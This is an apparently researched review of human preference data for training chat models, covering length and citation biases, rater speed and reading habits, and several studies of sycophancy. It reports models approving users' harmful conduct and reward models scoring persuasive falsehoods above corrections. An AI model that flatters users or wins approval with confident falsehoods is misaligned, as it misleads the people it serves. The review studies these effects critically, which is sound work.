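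The researchers then checked the citations in about 800 conversations. An automated process based on a language model split each answer into claims, retrieved the page cited for each claim, and judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Irrelevant and supporting citations had nearly equal coefficients, which suggests that voters mostly responded to the presence of citations. If most voters had opened the links, irrelevant citations should have helped much less than supporting ones.

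Other factors may explain part of the result. Answers with more cited claims also tend to be longer. The automated judge must have put some citations in the wrong category, which would make the two coefficients look more alike than they are. A claim with an irrelevant citation may still be true, so a voter who preferred such an answer didn't necessarily prefer a false one. Miroyan and colleagues describe the analysis as correlational.

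### Where longer answers don't win

Raters don't always prefer longer answers. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), crowdworkers compared pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. When other crowdworkers scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, the scores didn't rise with length either.

This study had little chance of finding a preference for long answers, because the researchers capped every answer at 128 tokens. Both answers in a pair also came from the same model, and the researchers told raters to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Bansal and colleagues say their result does not mean that people have no general preference for longer answers. It does show that a set of human labels can be free of an obvious length bias. Length also differed very little in another set of human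 preferences, described in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a more recent and much larger study, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 50,769 decisive votes collected up to June 2026 from people in Britain and the United States. Each participant talks to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice, then compares them on four aspects and picks an overall winner. After adjusting for the strength of the models, Prolific found that one standard deviation more verbosity multiplied the odds of winning by 0.96, which lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 49% between otherwise equal models.

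Prolific also reports that only about 15% of winners were the wordier of the two. The measure probably treats most pairs as equally wordy, because under a plain word count the shorter answer would have won about 85% of the time, which is inconsistent with odds of 0.96. Prolific says that a language model estimated its scores for surface features, so the verbosity scores may well reflect padding more than length. If so, the finding is that padded answers don't win, which is compatible with longer answers winning on Chatbot Arena. Participants' comments fit this reading, since they praised the same models for depth and complained about walls of text.

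### Is length the reason for the choice?

If a user asks whether chicken can be refrozen, a short correct answer just says yes. One longer answer might add a warning about meat left on the counter, and another might add a paragraph on the importance of food safety. A rater may prefer either of these to the short answer. The rater could be choosing the first for its warning, but the second adds little except length.

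A regression with no measure of content can't distinguish these cases. Suppose raters care only about completeness, and one standard deviation more of it adds 0.5 to an answer's score. If the correlation between completeness and length is 0.5, an answer that is one standard deviation longer will, on average, be half a standard deviation more complete, which adds 0.25 to its score. A regression that includes length but not completeness would then give a length coefficient of about 0.25, almost exactly Chatbot Arena's figure, even though these raters don't care about length.

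Including a score for each model doesn't solve the problem, because the score accounts for lasting differences between models, but the same model can answer one question thoroughly and the next thinly. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

In Showdown, answers that took longer to load did better with users, even after the regression adjusted for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of deeper thought, but adds that the real cause may be something it didn't measure. An unmeasured cause could also explain a link between length and user preference.

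The second round of the RSI Arena experiment comes a little closer to a test, because the agents changed their chatbots between rounds. The median answer from the chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. After adjustment for length and formatting, its expected share of votes against a reference model from NVIDIA rose from 23% to 45%. The adjustment was meant to remove the benefit of length, so something else seems to have improved as well. That is plausible, since 61 tokens leaves little room for a useful answer. But the regression may also have underestimated how much voters disliked very short answers, and three days of further training changed more than length.

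A proper test would change an answer's length without changing its useful content, which is difficult. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers reversed which of two answers was longer and asked the same people to judge again, but they acknowledge that the rewriting may also have changed the answers' quality. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise people's confidence, which is good evidence that length can affect judgement, but their participants rated single answers rather than choosing between two.

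### Are raters wrong to prefer longer answers?

Calling the preference a mistake requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the raters. Capability tests are one candidate. If voters rewarded formatting and length in error, a ranking adjusted for these features should agree better with such tests than the raw ranking does. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the two rankings and did not find that adjustment brought the ranking closer to the test results. They point out that controlling for length can remove a real sign of quality along with any bias, and recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

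This only weakly supports the voters' judgments. Test scores and user votes measure different things, so a ranking could become a better guide to the quality of everyday answers without matching test scores more closely.

Voters' preference for longer answers also seems to depend on the question. In Search Arena's votes, the coefficient for length fell to 0.156 on requests to look up a fact, less than half its overall value. One would expect this if voters partly want content, since a person who wants only a date has less use for an extra paragraph. A preference for length regardless of content would be about as strong on every kind of question.

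In Prolific's data, raters chose a more effective answer that was no wordier or more flattering than its rival about 2.5 times as often as they chose a less effective answer that was wordier or more flattering. However, a language model scored effectiveness, so the ratio depends on the model's estimate of what each person needed.

The clearest sign of error in these studies is that voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones. A citation is useful because it lets readers check a claim, which they can't do if it leads to an unrelated page. There is no comparable result for length in these votes, because nobody has established how much of the extra text was useless.

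Formatting may matter most at first sight. On Compar:IA, the link between bold text and winning was much weaker when users had exchanged several messages with the models before voting. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or more patience.

### How much style leaves unexplained

Length and formatting probably don't decide most votes, because programs that measured them couldn't reliably predict the winner. Prolific's programs predicted its participants' choices correctly about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They used everything Prolific could extract from the conversations, including length, structure, hedging, flattery and a language model's ratings of quality. Asking a language model to read both conversations and name the winner changed the accuracy by only about one percentage point.

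The 66% includes the ratings of quality, so style alone must explain less. Zilinskas and colleagues got a similar figure in France. Their formula classified 63.5% of votes correctly using only which two models were being compared and how each answer was formatted. Adding length and the language measures raised this only to 64.2%, even though they tested the formula on the same votes they had used to fit it.

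Prolific charges researchers and AI companies for access to human participants, so it has a commercial interest in finding that software can't replace them. The French result makes Prolific's 66% figure more credible, but that figure is not a general limit. In the first round of the RSI Arena experiment, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, so always picking the longer answer would have been more accurate there than Prolific's programs were in its study. The chatbots in RSI Arena differed widely in how much they wrote. Prolific found that its wrong predictions were concentrated among pairs of answers of similar quality, which differed little on any measure.

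People don't predict one another's choices very well either, so we can't assume that the remaining third of choices reflects substance that only a human can see. When Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the Search Arena comparisons, the experts agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, one crowdworker's choice matched the majority verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Prolific plans to show the same people the same comparisons twice, which should reveal how much of the unexplained third is a stable preference and how much changes from one day to the next.

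## Agreement with the user: how strong is the preference?

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user, or approving of what the user has done, when the claim calls for correction or qualification. Raters favour answers that agree with the user, but it is harder to establish how often that agreement is a mistake. For example, a user might ask whether thawed chicken can go back in the freezer, expecting a yes. Yes is the right answer if the chicken thawed in the fridge, but not if it spent all day on the counter. A rater who picks the agreeing answer in both cases is right once and wrong once, but a study that only counts agreement would count both choices the same way.

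Researchers have used "sycophancy" to describe quite different behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false factual claims, supporting a user's political views, endorsing a user's conduct in a personal conflict, and failing to question how a user describes a situation. Someone who dislikes an AI agreeing with false claims may still enjoy hearing that they acted well in a conflict.

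### Early evidence from Anthropic's comparisons

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in labels that Anthropic had used to train its early assistants. They took about 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 then judged which answer in each pair had more of each of 23 qualities, such as truthfulness, friendliness, an authoritative tone, and agreement with the user. The researchers fitted these judgements to the crowdworkers' choices:

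P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a quality, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that quality. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score difference split into parts a person can read.

The formula predicted the crowdworker's choice in 71.3% of the comparisons that were not used to fit it. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same collection reached about 72%, so the 23 qualities captured most of what a reward model could learn from these labels.

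No single quality changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences consistently had one of the largest effects, presumably close to six points. An authoritative tone mattered more in some reruns, and truthfulness also helped an answer win.

The agreement measure covers more than sycophancy, because GPT-4 judged which answer fitted the user's stated or implied preferences as well as their beliefs. A recipe without meat for someone who has said they are vegetarian would count as agreement, and a rater should prefer it. Including truthfulness in the formula deals with part of the problem, since the weight on agreement then describes pairs that GPT-4 judged equally truthful. Where GPT-4 misjudged the truth, the weight on agreement would include some of the effect of being right, much as the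 weight on length can include the effect of completeness.

### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people would choose an agreeing answer that was wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, from "vaccines are dangerous" to "all rocks are solid", and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. In each test, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The choice was between a correction that explained why the user was wrong and a persuasive argument that the user was right.

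Five crowdworkers compared each pair, giving 1,330 choices. Their only instructions were to say which answer was better and not to look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 showed a similar pattern. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Against a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right", the false answer scored higher 95% of the time. Length and detail probably explain much of that last figure, because the false answer was a full paragraph and the correction was one short sentence.

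The researchers deliberately made the test hard. They told a model to write false answers that would deceive the reader, generated 4,096 attempts at each answer, and kept the attempt that a reward model scored highest. They did not select the corrections this way. They also acknowledge that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true.

More importantly, the crowdworkers did not hold the beliefs in question, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people enjoy being told they were right. A false answer could persuade them but not flatter them, so their mistakes resemble the ones people make when an answer is worded confidently.

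The comparisons behind this evidence date from 2022 or earlier, and the answers came from models far weaker than current ones. Better models make fewer errors for raters to miss, but they can presumably also write more persuasive falsehoods.

### People judging advice about their own lives

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied agreement with users about their own conduct. They first measured how often 11 AI models explicitly approved of something a user had done or planned to do, excluding replies that took no clear position. On average, the models approved 49% more often than human respondents did.

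On general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and Cheng and colleagues put the models 48% higher. This is probably a difference in percentage points, which would give the models a rate of 87%, rather than the 58% implied by a relative increase. The article's chart labels each model's distance from the human rate, which fits the higher figure.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum's verdict was yes, so the human approval rate was zero. The models approved of the poster's behavior in 51% of these cases. They also approved in 47% of cases where users mentioned harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

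Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested how users respond to being told they were right or wrong. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes based on Reddit posts and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

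Afterwards, everyone rated the reply and their own position on seven-point scales. The figures below are estimated differences between people who got agreement and those who got disapproval.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
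| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Agreement raised people's opinion of the answer but made them less willing to apologise or put things right. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeing one. A warm tone did not change how people judged the dispute. Participants rated replies lower when they thought an AI had written them, but agreement in those replies influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

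Each participant in these experiments saw only one kind of answer, so nobody chose between two. The live-chat result can still be roughly compared with preference labels. The published confidence interval implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points within each group. If the ratings followed a bell curve, there is about a 59% chance that a random participant who got agreement would give a higher rating than one who got disapproval. That is a modest preference, given how sharply the two assistants differed.

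The experiments can't show whether people were rewarding agreement or punishing disapproval, because no participant got a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* do include an assistant that presents several perspectives without taking a side, which is the comparison needed to tell the two apart.

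It is also unclear how often the participants with real conflicts were wrong to like the agreement. The forum had judged the imagined disputes but not the real ones, and some of the participants had presumably behaved well. The live chat does show that the assistant's agreement changed people's view of the conflict. A person who leaves a conversation more certain they were right has less reason to give the answer a low rating, so the rating is not an independent check on the advice.

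Something similar can happen with factual questions. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to discover a hidden number rule with help from an AI. An ordinary chatbot held back discovery and inflated participants' confidence about as much as one the researchers had told to be sycophantic.

Existing preference labels on personal advice show a narrower pattern. *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the *Science* article's researchers, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 personal questions from three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but the researchers did not detect that they accepted the user's framing of the situation more often. Raters may therefore have valued comforting the user more than telling them they were right.

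### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) built a grader to distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement with a user's claims. A language model does most of the judging. It first finds each claim in the user's message and labels it valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on values or religion, or impossible to verify. It then rates the answer's response to that claim on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). A fixed table combines the label and the score to classify the response. For the chicken left on the counter, "yes, freeze it" would score 6 and count as inappropriate agreement. For the chicken from the fridge, "yes" would also score 6 but count as appropriate, while a firm "no" would count as inappropriate pushback.

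The grader also detects unstated agreement. If a user asks for help with a job application that exaggerates their qualifications, an assistant that writes it without questioning the exaggeration has gone along with it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three datasets: HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and a newer collection called Community Alignment. They kept only conversations in which the user made at least one claim. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the rejected one, regardless of whether the claim was true. The margin is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

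| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin in points | Equally agreeable | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 69.8% | 32,891 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 39.6% | 18,060 |

Ties in agreeability keep these margins small. Among pairs without a tie, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

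The margins for inappropriate agreement are even smaller: 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat the overall pattern as evidence against the simple account that people teach models to flatter them. But the margins are small mainly because 80% to 87% of pairs are ties, where usually both answers were acceptable or both had the same fault. When only one answer wrongly agreed, raters chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

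Raters were better at rejecting unjustified criticism. An answer that wrongly challenged a valid claim lost to one that didn't 74% of the time on Chatbot Arena, 61% in Community Alignment and 59% in HH-RLHF. So part of the general preference for agreeable answers is a reasonable preference for answers that don't dispute what the user got right.

### Why the datasets disagree about invalid moral claims

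The datasets differ most on moral and interpersonal claims, meaning claims about how the user should treat other people. In one example from the grader's test material, a tenant thinks a negligent landlord deserves a campaign of fake reviews. The table gives the margin for agreeable answers, in percentage points, for three kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
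|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly where it was least justified. They usually write their own prompts, so someone who asks about a quarrel may be judging advice about their own behaviour, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that paid crowdworkers played the user in HH-RLHF. The researchers suggest that Chatbot Arena voters pick whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment raters may think more explicitly about values.

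Community Alignment's instructions don't fit that explanation very well. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reproduces them in full. Paid raters in five countries were told to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company might value. They were not told to check whether the user was right. If permission to follow their own taste were enough to make raters strongly prefer agreement, that preference should have appeared in this dataset.

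Other parts of the procedure may matter more. Raters began with prompts the researchers had prepared, and only later wrote their own about something important to them. A rater judging answers to a prepared prompt has no personal belief for them to confirm. The prepared prompts also avoided politics, health and other sensitive subjects.

The answers also differed between the two datasets. In Community Alignment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote all of them, and for most it was told to produce a set of responses that "represent diverse values". A rater choosing among four such answers might pick the one closest to their own values, whether or not it agreed with the prompt. On Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models and may differ in quality as well as in agreement. The contrast between +23.4 and −2.3 is therefore good evidence that the setting affects preferences, but it can't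 isolate the effect of the instructions or the rater's role. Comparing prepared prompts with self-written ones within Community Alignment would come closer to doing so, and would test the conjecture that raters favour agreement more when the prompt is their own.

Two other patterns fit the idea that Chatbot Arena's voters were judging replies to their own messages. When users made a valid claim, the margin in favor of the more agreeable answer was 21.8 points if they seemed defensive or keen for approval, and 13.4 if they seemed open to criticism. When users who seemed open made an invalid claim, the margin was −3.5, a slight preference for the less agreeable answer. As the stakes rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A paid rater playing a user may become more careful when bad advice could do harm, while a real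 user with a serious problem may want reassurance more. Both explanations are guesses, because the two datasets also differ in the kinds of claims people made.

Some of the smaller margins may be chance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported every category with more than 100 pairs. With exactly 100 pairs, half of them tied, a margin could easily be 13 points too high or too low. Chance doesn't easily explain the +23.4, but the true margin behind the −2.3 may well be zero. Community Alignment's raters also didn't consistently reject unjustified agreement. Among its American raters, the margin for agreeing with invalid factual claims was +10.1, based on 375 pairs.

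All these results depend on an AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. To test it, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92%. In all 24 disagreements, the grader had flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority had not, so its labels probably overstate how common inappropriate agreement is.

The researchers repeated the main analysis with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The margins stayed positive, ranging across the three graders from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. But on individual pairs of answers, any two graders agreed only 54% to 61% of the time about which answer was more agreeable or whether the two were equal. If the graders' errors are random, they shrink the margins, and raters' real preference is somewhat stronger than the table suggests. The repeat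 covered only the overall margins, so the figures for invalid moral claims rest on one model's labels.

### Whose belief the answer confirms

The three bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because the person choosing the answer was in a different position in each.

Users who judge advice about their own lives have a stake in the answer. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated agreement higher even in disputes where outsiders thought the participants had behaved badly, and Chatbot Arena's margin on invalid moral claims is consistent with this. Giving these users more time or a reference book might not help much, because neither can show who was at fault in a quarrel and the agreeable answer has already made them more certain of their side. The clicks behind OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update also came from people rating answers to their own messages.

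A hired rater reading someone else's prompt has no personal stake in whether the answer agrees with the user. In Sharma and colleagues' test, crowdworkers mostly chose the answer that corrected the user, but they did so less often as the subject got harder, which suggests that they lacked knowledge. Better access to facts should help, though less so if raters thought their job was to guess what the user wanted to hear. An instruction to pick the "better" answer is vague enough to be read that way.

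When the user's claim is true, preferring agreement is correct, and such cases can dominate an average. Suppose 80% of users' claims are true, and raters favour the agreeable answer by 15 points on those. On the other 20%, they favour the correction by 5 points. The overall margin is

0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 5 = +11

This is almost the same as HH-RLHF's +10.6, but these imaginary raters tend to favour the right answer on both kinds of claim. The real raters did worse, because they also leaned slightly towards unwarranted agreement when the two answers differed on it. Detecting that requires more than an overall margin. Each claim must be labelled as true or false, and ordinary preference datasets don't contain those labels.

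Raters' preferences may also explain only part of the sycophancy in finished models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The chosen answers in the preference data scored slightly higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones, but the models had seen many more examples during supervised fine-tuning, and the most sycophantic datasets were used in that stage. Yang and colleagues point out that larger models, which had been through preference training themselves, wrote much of the fine-tuning material.

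## Why a quick comparison misses errors

A rater can tell from reading an answer how confident it sounds, how long it is and whether it agrees with the user. Unless the rater already knows the subject, checking whether the answer is true takes extra work, such as opening a source or redoing a calculation. How much of this work a rater can do depends on the evaluation window, the time and information the rater has before recording a judgement.

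### A minute to choose, an hour to check

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) timed 32 professional annotators as they compared pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. On average, they took 57.4 seconds to decide which answer was more helpful and 56.2 seconds to decide which was more harmless. These times leave out pauses of more than 30 seconds, so they may miss some silent reading or a search in another window. The same annotators took about five minutes to explain a judgement afterwards.

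Raters could spend that whole minute just reading. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) drew their own sample from HH-RLHF and left out the longest tenth. The prompt and two answers together averaged 356 words, which would take about 89 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, a typical adult reading speed. If the conversations in the timing study were about as long, many raters skimmed.

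The raters could also mark two answers as equal, and did so in 31% of the helpfulness judgements. If they had been forced to choose, they would have picked a winner in each of those pairs, and small differences in style might well have decided some of them.

Checking facts is much slower. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 170 answers from language models to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Software split the answers into separate claims, 11.3 per answer on average. Three professional annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the evidence. The 5,856 labels took them 294 hours, or about three minutes each. The researchers had already collected up to ten web pages for each claim, so the annotators didn't have to search for evidence.

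At that rate of three minutes per claim, one rater would need 60 minutes to check two answers with ten claims each, about 63 times as long as the average judgement in He and colleagues' study. At the $2.50 per label that Niwa and colleagues paid, checking the pair would cost $50.

The ratio is only a rough guide because the two tasks differ. The three minutes included reading the question and the full answer, judging the claim's importance, and copying out the passage that settled it. A rater who checked all the claims in an answer together would save some of that time, but one who had to find the sources would need more.

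Raters could save time by checking only the claims that directly answer the question. These made up a quarter of all claims, so checking them in two average answers would take about 17 minutes. But only 70 of the 250 refuted claims were among them, so raters would miss 72% of the errors, although the ones they caught would usually matter more.

Even with full checking, the annotators could not settle 29% of the claims from the pages they had. Of the claims they could settle, 21% were false. That figure probably overstates how often current models are wrong, because the answers came from older models such as GPT-4 and the questions covered subjects that attract misinformation. The time needed to check a claim presumably depends less on which model wrote it.

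Some comparisons take far longer than a minute. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a document. Simply choosing between two answers took about seven minutes on average (419 seconds). Even with the document in front of them, the raters agreed only moderately, scoring 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since people can want different things from an answer.

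Fast judgements aren't always careless. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities, with a median time of 5.2 minutes per pair. One person's median was 108 seconds, but leaving that person out changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the slower ones. But stories contain few facts to look up, so speed may do less harm when people judge stories than when they judge medical advice.

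### When most raters miss the error

A small calculation shows how missed errors turn into a reward for a wrong answer. The numbers in it are invented.

Answer A is correct but hedged, and answer B is wrong but confident. A rater catches B's error with probability d. Raters who miss the error choose B 65% of the time, because they like how it sounds. Raters who catch it still choose B 10% of the time, perhaps because they find it more useful in other ways. Overall,

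P(B preferred to A) = 0.10d + 0.65(1 − d) = 0.65 − 0.55d

Suppose 100 raters judge the pair and d is 0.2, so 20 catch the error. Two of those 20 choose B anyway, as do 52 of the 80 who miss it. B, the wrong answer, therefore wins by 54 votes to 46, which under the Bradley-Terry formula is a score advantage of ln(0.54 / 0.46), or 0.16.

| Raters who catch the error | Share choosing B | B's score advantage |
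|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 20% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 27% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 37.5% | −0.51 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

B loses its advantage once d exceeds 0.15 / 0.55, or about 0.27. Below that point, more labels from similar raters don't help.

The share of raters who must catch the error for the correct answer to win depends heavily on how much B's style appeals to those who miss it. If 56% of the raters who miss the error choose B, 13% of all raters must catch it. One standard deviation of extra length gave an answer that same 56% edge on Chatbot Arena. If 80% of the raters who miss the error choose B, 43% of all raters must catch it.

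Real detection rates can be lower than any of these thresholds. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers reported about one eleventh as many errors in authoritative answers as the authors did. If that ratio is a fair guide to d, B would win 60% of the time.

The calculation also ignores false alarms. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 marks that crowdworkers had made on texts, for example to flag an error, and judged only 45.3% correct, even though the workers had passed a qualifying task. A rater who sees an error in A that isn't there becomes more likely to choose B, so a careful but mistaken rater can skew a comparison as much as an inattentive one.

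### What raters read before they choose

To see what raters pay attention to, de Langis and colleagues had 300 crowdworkers judge 1,000 pairs of answers, with three people judging each pair. The screen blurred all the text until a participant moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record which words each person uncovered, in what order and for how long.

On average, participants spent a meaningful amount of time on 55% of the words in the answers. Some skipping is normal, because people usually pass over words such as "the" and "a" when they read. But participants read the beginnings of answers closely and skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected. Many seem to have made up their minds partway through, and if so, they could easily have missed an error in the last few sentences.

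In 54% of trials, participants went back to something they had already read. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. The researchers suggest people were confirming their choice before submitting it. Rereading can expose a contradiction or a clumsy explanation, but it doesn't make a plausible false date easier to spot.

Raters who disagreed with each other read the answers more slowly, spending 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for raters who agreed. They also moved between the prompt and the answers slightly more often, and were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers.

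De Langis and colleagues interpret the longer paths as a sign of indecision. When two answers are close in quality, raters take longer to decide and are more likely to disagree, so the difficulty of the pair could explain both. The longer paths therefore don't mean that careful reading makes judgements worse. The gap in reading time is also small, about six seconds over two answers of average length. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed, and the share of words people read made no clear difference.

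Agreement among raters is also a poor measure of accuracy, because three raters who all miss the same false claim still agree perfectly. Overall agreement in this experiment was low anyway, at 0.25 on a scale like Fleiss' kappa, which means two raters picked the same answer about 62% of the time. The blurred text may have contributed, since several pilot users complained that it slowed them down.

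Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, avoided the blurring by tracking people's eyes through their webcams. Their 59 crowdworkers asked language models about topics they had chosen and then judged the answers. They again paid the most attention to the early part of an answer. Even after the researchers had removed workers with poor gaze records or weak summaries of their conversations, some people read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer at all.

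Reward models that used only the question and the two answers predicted these workers' choices about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding records of mouse and eye movements raised this to 64%. This may be because people choose partly based on whatever they happen to read, or because they spend longer on an answer once they like it. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) also found different reading patterns for preferred and rejected answers among 24 people, but this kind of evidence can't show whether the reading or the preference came first.

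Chang and colleagues suggest that the answers themselves were poor predictors because they contained few errors that a newcomer to the topic would notice. If so, better models make the rater's job harder, because fewer of their mistakes are obvious.

### The rater's state of mind

People don't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants repeated 75 comparisons in a later session and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. When they had originally called one answer "much better", they preferred it again 73.9% of the time. For "slightly better", the figure was 58.6% (17 out of 29), which is hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers therefore used only the stronger preferences to test their models.

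If these changes are random, they weaken the average preference without favouring a particular kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that some may be systematic. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that immediately validate the user's feelings and delay practical advice. They also propose a way to audit models for signs of this.

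The paper's result is mathematical. Suppose a share f of labels comes from raters under strain, and the strain raises their probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ. The overall preference for that kind of answer then rises by f × δ. If 20% of labels are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, the overall shift is three points. An evenly matched pair would then split 53 to 47, which gives the favored answer a score advantage of 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift.

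Shared working conditions make such a shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in teams of 200, and the correlation between teammates' judgements is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters (1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1)).

This reasoning is sound, but it would apply to any lasting bias, such as a taste for bullet points. The paper's values are illustrative, and it includes no data from raters. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers.

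The paper makes five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating answers grows as they see more distressing material, but testing it would require records that only companies and their contractors hold. The planned test instead measures the emotional style of one openly available model, Tulu 3 8B, after three successive stages of training. GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons used to train that model, so the test would reveal little about tired or distressed people. The paper acknowledges that the test can only validate its measurements and can't show that raters' states caused anything.

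There is some evidence of fatigue from a related task. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the three. Agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. The researchers see this as labelling without much thought, but three people is a very small sample, and the later batches may have contained different texts.

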